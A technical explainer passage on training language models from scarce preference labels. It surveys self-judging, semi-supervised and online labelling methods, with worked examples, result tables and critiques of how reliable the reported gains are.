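SELF-JUDGE needs comparisons to teach the model to judge. Self-rewarding training, which Weizhe Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2024, uses a prompt instead. The model writes several answers, then follows marking instructions to give each a score of up to five. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair for DPO.

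Small models are poor at scoring answers, which is a weakness of this approach. Garg and colleagues found that prompted scores picked the right answer only 17% to 50% of the time on RewardBench. Much of that shortfall probably comes from ties, since the models often gave both answers the same score. Using the probability of "Yes" as the score avoids most ties because it is continuous.

They then trained Mistral 7B Instruct on its own answers to about 4,000 prompts, using different judges. The starting model's scores on five benchmarks average 50.8. (The paper reports 53.5, which doesn't match the individual scores.) Training on prompted marks lowered the average to 48.0, while training on "Yes" probabilities raised it to 54.4. Using an external reward model as the judge raised it to 53.1. Each figure comes from a single run on 500 questions per benchmark, so the gap between 54.4 and 53.1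 could easily be chance.

A model's preference can also be inferred from the probabilities it assigns to the answers, without prompting it for a verdict. The simplest method labels the more probable answer as the winner. But each extra token lowers an answer's probability, so this method favours short, stock phrases. The implicit reward corrects for that by comparing the model with the reference policy. Suppose answer A has a log-probability of −40 under the current model and −45 under the reference policy, while B has −30 and −31. B is far more probable, but preference training has raised A's log-probability by 5 and B's by only 1. Multiplying these increases by β = 0.1 gives implicit rewards of 0.5 for A and 0.1 for B, so A is labelled the winner.

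Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) built a method on this idea in *Spread Preference Annotation*. They first applied DPO to a Mistral model with 7 billion parameters, using 2,000 comparisons, or 3.3% of UltraFeedback. They then had the model write two answers to each of 8,000 new prompts, labelled the one with the higher implicit reward as the winner, and trained the model on these new comparisons. Two more rounds used 20,000 and 30,000 prompts. The 2,000 seed labels came from GPT-4's ratings, although the paper describes them as human.

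On AlpacaEval 2, training on the seed set alone gave a length-corrected win rate of 9.0% against GPT-4, and three rounds of self-labelling raised it to 15.4%. Zephyr, a public model built from the same base model with all of UltraFeedback, scored 11.8%, so 2,000 labels and a lot of sampling did better than the full set of labels. But Zephyr learned from other models' answers, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the self-labels from the effect of using fresh answers sampled from the model during training.

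Changing only the labelling rule gives a cleaner test. The length-corrected win rate was 10.6% after one round. A second round raised it to 12.8% when raw probability was used to label the answers, 13.6% with PairRM, an external reward model, and 15.1% with the implicit reward. Kim and colleagues suggest that PairRM did worse than the implicit reward because it stayed fixed while the model's answers became less like those PairRM was trained to score. Changyu Chen and colleagues developed a similar method, DICE, at about the same time, with more attention to controlling length.

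*SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) also uses the implicit reward, but it starts with every available label. It trains on the full preference dataset in the first round. In later rounds, it keeps the 70% of original pairs with the largest gaps in implicit reward and fills the remaining 30% with self-labelled pairs. On Anthropic's dialogues, a small model's win rate was 63.0% with repeated DPO, 65.4% with selection among the original pairs alone, and 66.1% with self-labelled pairs added. On forum-post summaries, the figures were 59.6%, 61.0% and 62.7%. With labels this plentiful, adding self-labelled pairs raised the win rate by only 0.7 points on the dialogues and 1.7 on the summaries.

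### What happens as the seed set shrinks

Kim and colleagues also varied the number of seed labels, so theirs is the most direct test of self-judging with scarce data. The table shows length-corrected win rates after two rounds of self-labelling. The starting model scored 7.6%.

| Seed comparisons | DPO on the seed set | With self-labelling | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 500 | 7.9% | 10.4% | 2.5 |
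| about 1,000 | 7.7% | 12.4% | 4.7 |
| 2,000 | 9.0% | 16.2% | 7.2 |
| about 6,000 | 11.4% | 18.5% | 7.2 |

Self-labelling with about 1,000 labelled comparisons beats DPO with 6,000. It looks less impressive when judged by how much of its gain survives a cut in labels, though it still does better than DPO. Reducing the seed set from 6,000 comparisons to 500 removes about 75% of the gain from self-labelling and 93% of the gain from DPO.

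The results keep improving as the seed set grows, at least up to 2,000 comparisons, which suggests that the seed set does more than bring out an ability the model already had. Self-labelling also helps least where labels are scarcest. The exact shape of the curve is uncertain, because three random seed sets of 2,000 comparisons gave rates between 13.8% and 16.4%.

Kim and colleagues also ran an experiment with no seed set. They computed the implicit reward from the difference between a public instruction-tuned Mistral model and its base model. Self-labelling raised the instruction-tuned model's length-corrected win rate from 10.1% to 11.6%. Its earlier instruction training evidently helped it judge answers, but the gain was much smaller than with 2,000 task-specific labels.

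### Random errors and shared errors

How useful self-labels are depends on how often the judge is wrong and whether its mistakes follow a pattern. If the mistakes are random, they shrink the average margin in favour of the better answer, just as noise in human labels does. When a fraction ε of labels is wrong, the margin is multiplied by 1 − 2ε, and the number of pairs needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)².

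A judge that is right 75% of the time has a margin factor of 0.5, and one that is right 60% of the time has a factor of 0.2. The weaker judge therefore needs (0.5/0.2)² = 6.25 times as many pairs, which is tolerable if extra pairs require only computing time. The RewardBench results suggest that 60% is realistic for small models judging chat.

The same factor appears in a theorem by Xu, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *COACT*, about mixing M correct labels from an outside judge with N self-labels:

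$$\frac{\text{Gap}_{\text{outside labels only}}}{\text{Gap}_{\text{mixed}}} \;\ge\; \sqrt{1+\frac{N(1-2\varepsilon)^2}{M}}$$

The gap is how far the trained policy falls short of the ideal one. Suppose a policy is trained on 1,000 outside labels, with or without 20,000 self-labels. Leaving out the self-labels makes the gap at least 2.4 times as large if they are right 75% of the time, and at least 1.3 times as large if they are right 60% of the time. Under these assumptions, self-labels help whenever the judge is right more than half the time.

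The theorem assumes that errors are random, but a self-judge's errors usually aren't. If the longer answer is better in 75% of pairs, a judge that always picks the longer one is right 75% of the time without assessing quality. It mislabels every pair where the shorter answer is better, and training on another 20,000 of its labels would only reinforce the mistake. A judge with random errors could have the same accuracy on held-out comparisons, so the developer has to check which pairs the judge gets wrong, for instance by measuring accuracy separately on pairs that the shorter answer won.

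### How errors compound over several rounds

A small seed set makes a model more likely to learn shortcuts such as favouring longer answers, and repeated self-labelling can then strengthen them. Suppose that after training on the seed set, the longer of two equally good answers has an implicit reward 0.2 higher. The model then gives the longer answer a 55% chance of winning. But the self-label records only the winner, so the longer answer wins every such pair, and DPO treats each win as certain. Training can therefore widen this gap even though no outside judge has expressed a view on length. If the gap grows to 1, a shorter answer in the next round has to be better by more than one point to win.

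The results of Kim and colleagues show signs of length bias. With Llama 3 8B Instruct, self-labelling raised the plain win rate from 25.4% to 34.8%, but the length-corrected rate rose only from 24.2% to 25.0%, so nearly all of the apparent gain was associated with longer answers. For the main Mistral model, the plain rate rose from 19.9% after two rounds to 21.1% after three, while the length-corrected rate fell from 16.2% to 15.4%. This drop is well within the variation between seed sets, but a growing length bias would produce the same pattern.

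Other experiments over several rounds mostly found diminishing gains. Lee and colleagues repeated SELF-JUDGE from its own output and got smaller improvements each time, although the model remained as good a judge as before. Xu and colleagues added new outside labels in every round. Their Qwen model with 4 billion parameters rose from 69.2% to 73.9% on competition mathematics in the first round and reached 75.6% by the third, but the fourth added less than 0.1 points. Ko and colleagues saw a similar limit when they increased the number of self-labelled pairs within a round. Performance improved up to twice the number of pairs in the original dataset, then dropped slightly at three times.

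Freezing the judge prevents a bias that enters the policy from returning to the judge. Lee and colleagues found a modest benefit, with a win rate of 44.9% for a frozen judge and 42.4% for one that changed with the policy. But as the policy changes, its answers become less like those a frozen judge was trained on, which Kim and colleagues gave as the reason for PairRM's weaker results. Updating the judge between rounds, as they did, may be a reasonable compromise.

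### What a convergence proof can guarantee

In *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied whether this kind of training converges. They analysed SAIL, a 2024 method that applies the DPO loss to pairs of answers the current model has just written. Each weight update changes both the loss and the answers used to compute it. They proved that the objective has a single well-behaved peak near the starting point, but the guarantee holds only while β times the distance the model's weights have moved stays below about 0.17.

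To extend it, they subtract a penalty, γ KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ). This reverses the usual direction of the KL divergence. It averages over the reference policy's answers, so the penalty becomes large if training makes any of the reference policy's common answers very unlikely. With a large enough γ, the new objective J satisfies

$$\|\nabla J(\theta)\|^2 \ge 2\mu\,\big(J(\theta^*)-J(\theta)\big)$$

for some positive μ, where θ* is the best set of weights within the permitted region. The left side is the squared steepness of the objective. It can be near zero only when J is near its maximum, so training can't stall at a poor policy. The number of labelled samples needed to get within ε of the maximum then grows roughly as (1/ε) log(1/ε). The penalty also moves the maximum, and the resulting loss on the original objective is bounded by a term that increases with γ².

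The proof assumes that the model's scores are linear in the weights, which corresponds to training only the last layer, but the penalty also helped in ordinary fine-tuning. On UltraFeedback, Llama 3 8B beat the dataset's preferred answers 22% of the time after DPO, 23% after SAIL and 34% after SAIL with the penalty.

Wu and colleagues take the self-labels as given, so none of this is evidence about whether the labels are right. A frozen judge that always favours longer answers could satisfy the assumptions as well as an expert could, and training would then reliably converge on long answers.

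### Keeping the errors in check

One remedy is to trust the model's uncertain labels less. In each round, Kim and colleagues found the 10% of pairs on which the model was least confident and trained on them with a 90% preference for the chosen answer instead of 100%. To make the confidence estimates less dependent on the model that had assigned the labels, they used a version of the current model pushed further in the direction training had already taken it. The full procedure raised the length-corrected win rate from 14.4% to 15.4%, a small part of the total gain. A confidence filter also can't catch errors the model is confident about.

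Developers can also keep training on the original labels. Ko and colleagues compared mixtures of original and self-labelled pairs in training sets of the same size, and mixtures with 30% to 70% self-labelled pairs did better than either kind alone. This is fairly strong evidence for keeping the original pairs in training, but their original dataset was large. A developer with 600 comparisons who copied the 70:30 mixture would add only 180 self-labelled pairs, and adding many more would leave the original pairs heavily outnumbered.

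Length bias is easier to deal with because the developer can measure length. A common correction subtracts a small amount from an answer's score for each token before choosing the winner. Ko and colleagues used no explicit correction but kept only the original pairs with large implicit-reward gaps. The trained model's rewards then tracked GPT-4's scores more closely, and length less closely, than under the other selection rules they tried. They also averaged implicit rewards over successive rounds, so that a quirk of one round had less influence on the labels. These methods help with a bias that someone has thought to look for or one that changes from round to round, but a stable, unnoticed bias would probably remain.

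CoAct, a method from Xu and colleagues, still uses an outside judge for the labels most likely to be wrong. The model solves each problem eight times. CoAct then pairs a solution that has the most common final answer, as the preferred one, with a solution that has the least common answer, as the rejected one. If about half or more of the eight solutions agree, the pair can serve as a self-label. In each round, CoAct sends 300 pairs to the outside judge. Some have the least agreement. The others have high agreement but come from problems that, judging by the model's internal representations, are unlike any the judge has already confirmed.

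In the last round with Llama 3 8B, consistency was a good guide to accuracy overall, with a correlation of at least 0.95 between the two, but the exceptions were concentrated among those unfamiliar problems. Between 83% and 87% of the pairs chosen this way were wrong, even though the model had answered consistently.

On school mathematics, the outside labels alone raised the same Llama model's score from 23.5% to 36.4% over four rounds. Adding self-labels raised it to 41.2%, and having the model write extra problems similar to those it had solved raised it further to 43.6%. On harder competition problems, where the model started at 4.6%, the outside labels alone brought it to 12.0%, and self-labels added only 0.2 points. After the first round on these problems, the full method scored 8.5%, lower than even random selection of pairs for the outside judge, which scored 11.4%, but it was ahead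 by the third round.

That early setback fits the way a majority vote works, since a model's agreement with itself is useful only if the model is already fairly good at the task. If it gets a problem right 40% of the time and its mistakes vary, the right answer will usually be the most common of eight sampled answers. But if it is right 5% of the time and makes one particular mistake 15% of the time, taking more samples makes that mistake more likely to win the vote.

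The outside judge in these experiments was GPT-5 with the answer key, not a person, and every task had answers that a program could match and count. In open-ended conversation, two good replies to the same message, such as one from someone panicking about a presentation, may have hardly a word in common, so a developer would first need another way to tell when the model agrees with itself before using CoAct there.

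## The case for extending a small labelled set

Many developers already have answers that people wrote for another purpose and that nobody has compared. A clinic may have thousands of doctors' replies to patients, which it can use at no extra cost, but money for only a few hundred comparisons. Lee, Lim and colleagues (2025), in *Semi-Supervised Preference Optimization with Limited Feedback*, estimate that an expert comparison costs $10 to $30 and takes five to ten minutes, so 600 would cost $6,000 to $18,000.

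The argument for using unlabelled answers is that good and poor answers tend to form separate groups. If a thousand points on a page fall into two clear clusters, one label in each cluster is enough to sort them all. Good answers to patients may likewise resemble one another, for instance by addressing the question asked and putting the steps in order. A few labelled comparisons would then be enough to identify the better group, and the unlabelled answers would show where that group ends.

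In self-judging, the model being trained labels answers it has just written. The methods in this section add something from outside that model, such as an existing collection of text, a separate reward model or a small network that generates new pairs. The two groups overlap, because some of these methods still score answers with the probabilities of the model being trained, and their errors can compound as they do in self-judging.

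### Sorting single answers with a threshold

Ordinary fine-tuning data have one answer per prompt, so there is no pair to label. Semi-supervised preference optimisation (SSPO) gives each answer a score instead:

$$r_\theta(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens, so the score is β times the average log-probability per token under the model in training. The labelled comparisons teach the model to score winners above losers. SSPO then estimates how the two sets of scores are distributed and picks the threshold δ that minimises

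$$R(\delta) = P_w\int_{-\infty}^{\delta} p_w(r)\,dr + P_l\int_{\delta}^{\infty} p_l(r)\,dr$$

The first term is the share of winners that fall below the threshold δ, and the second is the share of losers above it. P_w and P_l are the assumed proportions of good and bad answers. An unpaired answer above δ gets the pseudo-label "preferred" and one below it gets "rejected", and training pushes each further from δ. Training starts on the labelled pairs alone and gradually shifts weight to the unpaired answers.

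How well this works depends on how much the two distributions overlap. If both are Gaussian with the same spread and their means are one standard deviation apart, the best threshold mislabels 31% of answers. If the means are two standard deviations apart, it mislabels 16%.

Lee and colleagues (a different group from the one behind SELF-JUDGE) prove that a threshold can separate every labelled winner from every labelled loser with probability at least 1 − α. The scores must have tails no heavier than a Gaussian's, and the means must be far enough apart. With M comparisons and the same spread σ for both groups, the condition works out as

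$$\mu_w - \mu_l \ge 2\sigma\sqrt{2\log(2M/\alpha)}$$

For 611 comparisons and α = 0.05, the means have to be nine standard deviations apart, which leaves practically no overlap. The theorem also covers only the labelled answers. The method needs the same threshold to sort the unlabelled answers correctly, and the theorem does not guarantee this.

A single threshold also requires scores that mean the same thing across prompts, but comparisons determine only the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt. A correct answer to "What is the capital of France?" is probably far more predictable, token by token, than a good letter of condolence. The threshold could therefore sort prompts by how predictable their answers are.

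This problem hardly arises in a toy experiment where each prompt was ten random words and the shortest word was preferred to the longest, so word length was related to preference in roughly the same way across prompts. With ten comparisons and 1,000 unpaired answers, SSPO reached 84% accuracy and DPO 74%. With 100 comparisons the figures were 96% and 85%, and with 1,000 comparisons both methods reached about 98%. When such structure exists, unlabelled answers can apparently replace many labels.

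### Sorting the text or simply imitating it

The main experiment used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model, comparisons from UltraFeedback, and 20,786 unpaired answers from UltraChat, a collection of ChatGPT-written conversations. The table gives length-corrected win rates on AlpacaEval 2. "Self-labelling" is Kim and colleagues' method of labelling the model's own answers by implicit reward.

| Comparisons | DPO | Self-labelling | SSPO | DPO plus imitation of UltraChat |
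|---|---|---|---|---|
| 611 (1%) | 17.0% | 18.2% | 26.7% | 26.5% |
| 6,113 (10%) | 18.0% | 19.1% | 30.0% | 29.5% |
| 61,135 (100%) | not reported | 26.2% | 32.4% | not reported |

SSPO with 611 comparisons did slightly better than self-labelling with a hundred times as many. But DPO plus plain supervised training on the same UltraChat answers, all treated as good, came within 0.2 points of SSPO at 1% and 0.5 points at 10% (last column). Nearly all of SSPO's gain over DPO therefore came from training on a stronger model's answers rather than from sorting them into good and bad.

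The DPO baseline was also barely trained. It had one pass through 611 comparisons in batches of 64, which is about ten weight updates, while SSPO had more than 600 updates and a learning rate 20 times higher.

Results on other models were less striking. With Llama 3 8B and 611 comparisons, SSPO scored 14.8%, level with the 14.9% of semi-supervised reward modelling (SSRM). SSRM is the simplest method that uses a separate labeller. It trains a reward model on the comparisons, then uses that model to pseudo-label new pairs when its confidence is at least 80%. On Mistral, SSRM also scored 14.9%, below plain DPO's 17.0%. This may be because 611 comparisons are too few to train a decent reward model, as the 2022 scaling experiments would suggest.

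Lee and colleagues also trained models on medical data, using 1,093 comparisons and about 20,000 unpaired answers. SSPO outperformed the other methods with a Llama-based model, but with a Mistral-based one, plain DPO had the best length-corrected win rate, 8.7%. The benchmarks were again AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench, so these results measure general chat ability after medical training, not medical skill.

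For the clinic, the sensible first step is probably to fine-tune on its doctors' replies and see how well that works. Sorting should matter more when the collection contains many bad answers, but UltraChat's answers seem mostly good.

### Making new pairs inside a model's representations

*Limited Preference Data?* (Tao, Du and Li, 2025) needs no unlabelled answers. Its method, LENS, makes variations on the embeddings of the labelled answers, without writing new text. An embedding is the list of numbers (4,096 here) with which a language model internally represents a prompt and answer. The language model stays frozen, and a small network on top learns to turn an embedding into a reward.

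LENS uses a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress data and reconstruct them, to reduce each embedding to 16 numbers. It adds random noise to these numbers, keeps the most plausible results and expands them back to full size. Each new embedding keeps the label of the answer it came from. The autoencoder's training also pushes preferred and rejected embeddings apart, but too much separation makes the new pairs so easy that the reward model learns little from them.

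The labels carry over only if the noise is small compared with the difference in quality. The guarantee puts this as

$$r^*(\hat e^+) - r^*(\hat e^-) \ge r^*(e^+) - r^*(e^-) - O\big(\sigma_{\text{noise}}\sqrt{d_{\text{VAE}}}\big) - O(\epsilon_{\text{rec}})$$

where e⁺ and e⁻ are the original embeddings, the hats mark their variations, r* is the best reward function that the small network can represent, d_VAE is the 16 dimensions, and ε_rec is the reconstruction error. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, the noise term is 0.4 times an unspecified constant. A pair with a clear winner should keep its label, but a close pair may not.

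A second theorem shows that the enlarged dataset gives a smaller error than the original, provided that the original is big enough. The required size grows at least in proportion to the dimension of the embeddings, but the constant of proportionality isn't given. We therefore can't tell from the theorem whether 100 or even 1,000 comparisons are enough, so the case for extending a small set rests on experiments.

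A reward model based on Llama 3.1 8B was trained on 1,000 comparisons and then used to pick the best of 16 answers. A public reward model served as the gold judge and scored the chosen answers. On Anthropic's dialogues, the average gold score rose from 1.43 with the original comparisons to 1.94 with four times as many pairs and 2.20 with eight times as many. On forum-post summaries, it rose from 0.78 to 1.44 with four times as many pairs and 1.48 with eight times as many.

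The main alternative was to have the language model write new answers and a reward model label them. With eight times the data, a fully fine-tuned reward model reached 1.93 on the dialogues and 1.23 on the summaries. This baseline was demanding because the labelling model had been trained on the complete datasets, each with more than 100,000 comparisons. LENS was also much faster, taking 0.4 hours in total on one A100 processor, compared with 5.2 hours for the alternative.

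It is a little odd that noise around 1,000 pairs helped more than labels informed by 100,000. Perhaps the noise keeps the reward model from memorising its few examples, but that can't be the whole explanation, because adding noise directly to the embeddings, without an autoencoder, left the score almost unchanged at 1.46.

Tao and colleagues varied the seed set from 100 to 50,000 comparisons and found that the fourfold augmentation helped at every size. With 100 comparisons, it raised the score from 0.68 to 0.93, still well below the 1.43 from 1,000 real comparisons without augmentation. If the unaugmented score rises evenly with the logarithm of the number of labels between 100 and 1,000, the synthetic pairs were worth about as much as another 100 real ones. That is a useful saving for half an hour of computing, but the method helps least when labels are scarcest, since the gain was twice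 as large with 1,000 comparisons.

A better reward model also led to a better language model. When two reward models each chose the training answers for 1,000 prompts, GPT-4 preferred the language model trained on the LENS reward model's choices 61% of the time.

### Methods described as few-shot

"Few-shot" normally means learning from a handful of examples. Zhao, Bai and Zhao (2025), in *GEM*, use it for 3,000 comparisons. A Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters first learns to imitate the preferred answers. It then writes up to five answers to each prompt, with its reasoning, and GEM scores each one by entropy, which measures how undecided the model was about the next token:

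$$S(a) = -H_{\text{final}}(a) + \lambda\, H_{\text{top}}(a)$$

H_final is the entropy at the final answer, H_top is the average entropy over the most uncertain steps of the reasoning, and λ is the weight on H_top. An answer scores well if the model spread probability across several options during the reasoning but concentrated it on one at the end. With λ = 0.5, an H_final of 0.1 and an H_top of 2.0 give a score of 0.9. If H_top were only 0.4, the score would be 0.1. Training then makes answers with above-average scores more likely and the others less likely.

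This is close to self-judging, and the formula contains no human label. The comparisons affect the score mainly through the initial imitation. A model that reasons at length and then confidently reaches a false conclusion would also score highly, so the score can only be as good as the model's calibration.

GEM nevertheless predicted preferences well. Its accuracy averaged 75.7% over three benchmarks, compared with 64.4% for DPO. With a sixth as many comparisons (500), its accuracy fell to 63.0%, which cut its lead over guessing by about half.

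Zhao and colleagues also built a medical dataset from an online question-and-answer service, with 3,000 comparisons for training and 500 for validation. On the validation set, GEM agreed with the recorded preferences 78.2% of the time, RLHF 72.5% and DPO 70.1%. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because the same 500 comparisons were used to decide how long to train. This also means the methods used 3,500 labelled comparisons in total. Experts labelled some of the pairs, and others may have been labelled using "heuristic signals".

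Activation reward models are much closer to the usual meaning of few-shot. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025) describes a judge that needs 12 to 130 labelled examples per group of tests and leaves the model's weights unchanged. The researchers show the model the examples and record the outputs of its attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. They average these outputs and search for the heads that matter most to the judgement. To judge a new answer, they insert the averages at those heads and use the model's probability of answering "Yes" as the reward.

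The tests used two vision-language models with 7 billion parameters. On RewardBench, a Qwen model was right 72.0% of the time with no examples and 74.6% with eight examples in its prompt. The activation method raised this to 76.1% with 12 examples and 77.2% with 130. Fine-tuning a small add-on to the model with 130 examples gave 73.6%. Since going from 12 examples to 130 added only 1.1 points, the examples were probably just helping the model use an ability it already had.

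Nobody in these experiments trained a language model against the resulting rewards, so they don't show how the judge would stand up to optimisation.

### When unlabelled answers stop resembling labelled ones

All these methods assume that what a model learns from the comparisons also holds for the unlabelled material. LENS assumes this only for close neighbours of the labelled answers, while SSPO assumes it for whatever text the developer has.

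Preference training itself weakens the assumption because it changes the model's answers. Lang, Huang and Li (2024), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models with Reward Learning on Policy*, note that in an earlier study RLHF more than doubled the average length of a model's answers. A reward model trained on the short answers then has to score the long ones.

Their remedy uses the new answers without human labels. They trained a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model with RLHF on 10,000 comparisons, had it write ten answers per prompt, and retrained the reward model in one of two ways. The first teaches the reward model, without pseudo-labels, to represent two answers to the same prompt by what they have in common and ignore surface differences. The second groups the ten answers by meaning. If the largest group is big enough, the method labels an answer from it as preferred and an answer from outside it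 as rejected.

After a new round of RLHF with the retrained reward model, simulated judges put the win rate against an older OpenAI model at 49.1% with the first method and 50.2% with the second, up from 46.8%. With human labels and human judges, it rose from 55.1% to 56.5% and 57.4% respectively. Much of the benefit therefore came from adapting the reward model to the new answers, which is less risky than inventing labels for them.

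A harder test is to train and evaluate on data from different sources. After training on comparisons from the public Skywork collection, GEM was right 77.1% of the time on UltraFeedback and 74.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safety. DPO's accuracy fell by a similar amount between the two datasets, from 66.1% to 64.0%. These results are encouraging, but the Skywork pairs covered a variety of instructions and may have included safety questions, so this tests transfer to new datasets more than to a subject missing from the training data.

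The activation method was tested on a different kind of shift, using a benchmark called PreferenceHack, which pairs correct answers with wrong ones that GPT-4o-mini has made longer, tidier or more cheerful. When the wrong answer had been made longer, the Qwen model picked the correct one only 1.4% of the time with no examples and 78.4% of the time with 80. The second model, LLaVA, improved from 14.5% to 49.2%, which is still no better than guessing.

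Eighty comparisons can clearly overturn a strong bias, but it is less clear whether they teach good judgement. The wrong answer was the padded one in both the examples and the test, so a judge that had learned only to prefer short answers would do very well. On ordinary data, where the longer answer is often better, such a judge would wrongly favour the shorter one.

A confidence filter may not catch such mistakes. In the CoAct experiments, consistent answers were usually wrong on the most unfamiliar problems.

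### A seed set with no refusals

A gap in the seed set can lead to labelling mistakes. Suppose a developer has 600 labelled comparisons about cooking, travel and office work, in which the more complete answer usually won. The unlabelled pool has 20,000 prompts with two answers each. In 1,000 of them, the user asks for help with something dangerous, and one answer refuses while the other gives full instructions. A model trained on the seed set could label the instructions as the better answer because they are more complete.

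The reward model's training data included no comparisons with refusals. The model has learned to favour complete answers, so it might score the instructions 1.5 points above the refusal. Under the Bradley-Terry model, that gap means an 82% probability that the instructions are better, which passes SSRM's 80% filter. All 1,000 pairs could then enter the training data with the wrong label.

The developer would have trouble noticing the problem. Held-out comparisons from the same seed set contain no refusals, so accuracy on them wouldn't change. Even a random check of the pool might not reveal the problem. If 80% of the other pseudo-labels are right, the dangerous prompts lower overall accuracy only to 76%.

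The other methods would fail in different ways. SSPO scores answers by how predictable they are, and a stock refusal is very predictable for a model that has already had some safety training, so SSPO could mark even needless refusals as preferred. Grouping answers by meaning, as Lang and colleagues do, favours whatever the model does most often, so if seven of its ten answers comply with the request, complying may become the preferred behaviour. LENS would add no false labels about refusals, because noise around an answer about cooking is unlikely to produce anything like a refusal, but for the same reason it would not fill the gap.

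Good unlabelled text can sometimes fill gaps in the labelled data. Lee and colleagues looked for test questions that resembled something in the unlabelled UltraChat data but nothing in the labelled comparisons, and found one about sewing on a button. The SSPO model answered with numbered steps much like those in an UltraChat answer. But the method works by imitation, so it would work just as well on a collection of harmful instructions.

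Labelling some examples of the missing kind is a more dependable repair. *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* suggests that a few examples define a narrow criterion such as safety better than a broad one such as mathematics. Its results only partly support this. On the text benchmark, examples raised both models' accuracy on safety by about two points, but raised their accuracy on reasoning by eight and 16 points. On a benchmark that includes images, however, LLaVA chose the right answer in 4.9% of safety pairs without examples and 81.6% with them, while its accuracy on mathematics didn't improve. A model that is wrong 95% of the time on a two-way choice can already tell the answers apart. In a case like that, a hundred or so labels can show the model which answer is better, while 20,000 unlabelled answers can't.

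## The case for labelling the current model's answers

Preference training itself creates gaps in the labelled data, because it changes the answers a model gives. Suppose early labels favour warm replies to someone panicking about a presentation. After some training, the model starts every reply with a long paragraph of sympathy and leaves the practical advice until the end. The early comparisons contain no replies like that, so more training on them is unlikely to fix the problem. A new comparison between a long and a short expression of sympathy addresses it directly. On this view, a developer who can collect only a few labels should label the model's current answers, because labels on old answers may concern faults it no longer has.

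Ziegler and colleagues tested the idea in 2019 by training summarisers on 60,000 human choices collected in two ways. In the offline version, people chose only among the starting model's summaries. In the online version, they kept labelling new summaries during reinforcement learning. Labellers preferred the online model's summaries of forum posts 71% of the time according to the paper's introduction, but 64% according to its results table. The table gives 65% for news articles. On the style tasks, with 5,000 choices, online labelling made little or no difference. Labellers split evenly on sentiment and favoured the online model 52% to 48% on descriptive writing. Ziegler and colleagues suggest this may be because the style tasks need so little data.

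The 64% summarisation result is less secure than it appears. In the same experiments, the online model trained on 60,000 choices beat the one trained on 30,000 only 40% of the time, so chance differences between training runs could account for much of the gap. The judges also came from the same pool as the people who trained the models. They liked copied sentences so much that they preferred the online model's summaries of forum posts to human-written ones 96% of the time, so a model could have won by learning that taste more thoroughly.

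### Four ways of collecting labels

The strongest evidence for fresh labels comes from Google DeepMind's *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026). The researchers started with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model that had received supervised fine-tuning but no preference training. They collected one comparison for each of 200,000 training prompts from an internal collection covering writing, coding, mathematics and other subjects. A reward model built on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback judged the comparisons. It scored both answers and picked the winner at random, using Bradley-Terry probabilities based on those scores, so the labels were noisy.

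They compared four methods, all of which received labels in batches of 64:

| Method | Where the labelled answers come from | When the models learn |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | The starting model | Once, after all the labels are in |
| Periodic | The latest model, replaced every 25,600 labels | From scratch at each replacement |
| Online | The current model: two of 16 answers, picked at random | After every batch |
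| Information-directed | The current model: the two of 16 answers whose comparison is most uncertain | After every batch |

The measure of success was the average probability that the judge would prefer the trained model's answer to the starting model's on 1,000 held-out prompts. The information-directed method needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match offline RLHF with 200,000. A newsletter review, The Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, notes that the periodic and plain online methods also beat the offline one but did not match the information-directed one. The tenfold reduction in labels therefore comes from both labelling current answers and choosing which of them to compare.

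### Keeping online training from collapsing

Earlier online algorithms improved for a while and then got sharply worse, even though new labels kept arriving. Going back to an earlier checkpoint or lowering the learning rate avoided the worst of the decline, but the resulting models performed worse than those from the new method.

The remedy was a small change to how the language model learns. For an answer y and a rival y′ to the same prompt x, the update is

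$$\Big(p_\phi(y \succ y' \mid x) - \tfrac{1}{2} + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

minus a penalty for drift. The reward model supplies p, the probability that y would win, and the gradient ∇ gives the change in weights that makes y more likely. Each pair enters twice, once in each order. If p is 0.7, then without ε the first answer gets a push of +0.2 and the second gets −0.2. The new term ε is a small positive constant, which Asghari and colleagues call an affirmative nudge. With ε = 0.05, an invented value, the pushes become +0.25 and −0.15.

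It is a little surprising that the nudge works, because in textbook reinforcement learning, adding the same constant to every reward makes no difference on average. The pushes towards every answer, in proportion to how often each appears, cancel out. Here they don't, at least partly because the model samples each token from its five most likely options, so the nudge steadily moves probability towards those options and away from everything else. That probably counteracts the downward pushes, which lower the probability of losing answers without controlling where that probability goes. DPO has a similar weakness, and the supervised term added to its loss has a similar effect to the nudge.

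The drift penalty pulls the model towards a moving average of its own recent weights, whereas ordinary RLHF pulls it towards a fixed reference policy. The model can therefore move a long way from its starting point as long as it moves slowly. This suits online collection, because new labels are collected on the model's current answers. With a fixed dataset, a model trained with this penalty would move away from the labelled answers.

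Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the language model directly from the labels, without a reward model. Their best version did somewhat better than offline RLHF but much worse than the online method with a reward model. One likely reason is that a reward model allows more training from each label. After every batch, the reward model scores all 16 answers to each labelled prompt, and the language model trains on the best and worst of them as well as on the labelled pair. The reward model then scores 16 answers to each of 64 further prompts, which need no labels for this step, and the language model trains on the best and worst of those too.

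### Finding the comparison the model is least sure about

To choose a pair of answers to label, the information-directed method has to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. The answers may be equally good, so the label would be random and mostly a waste to collect. Or one may be clearly better, but the reward model hasn't yet learned which. In both cases, an ordinary reward model might give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred.

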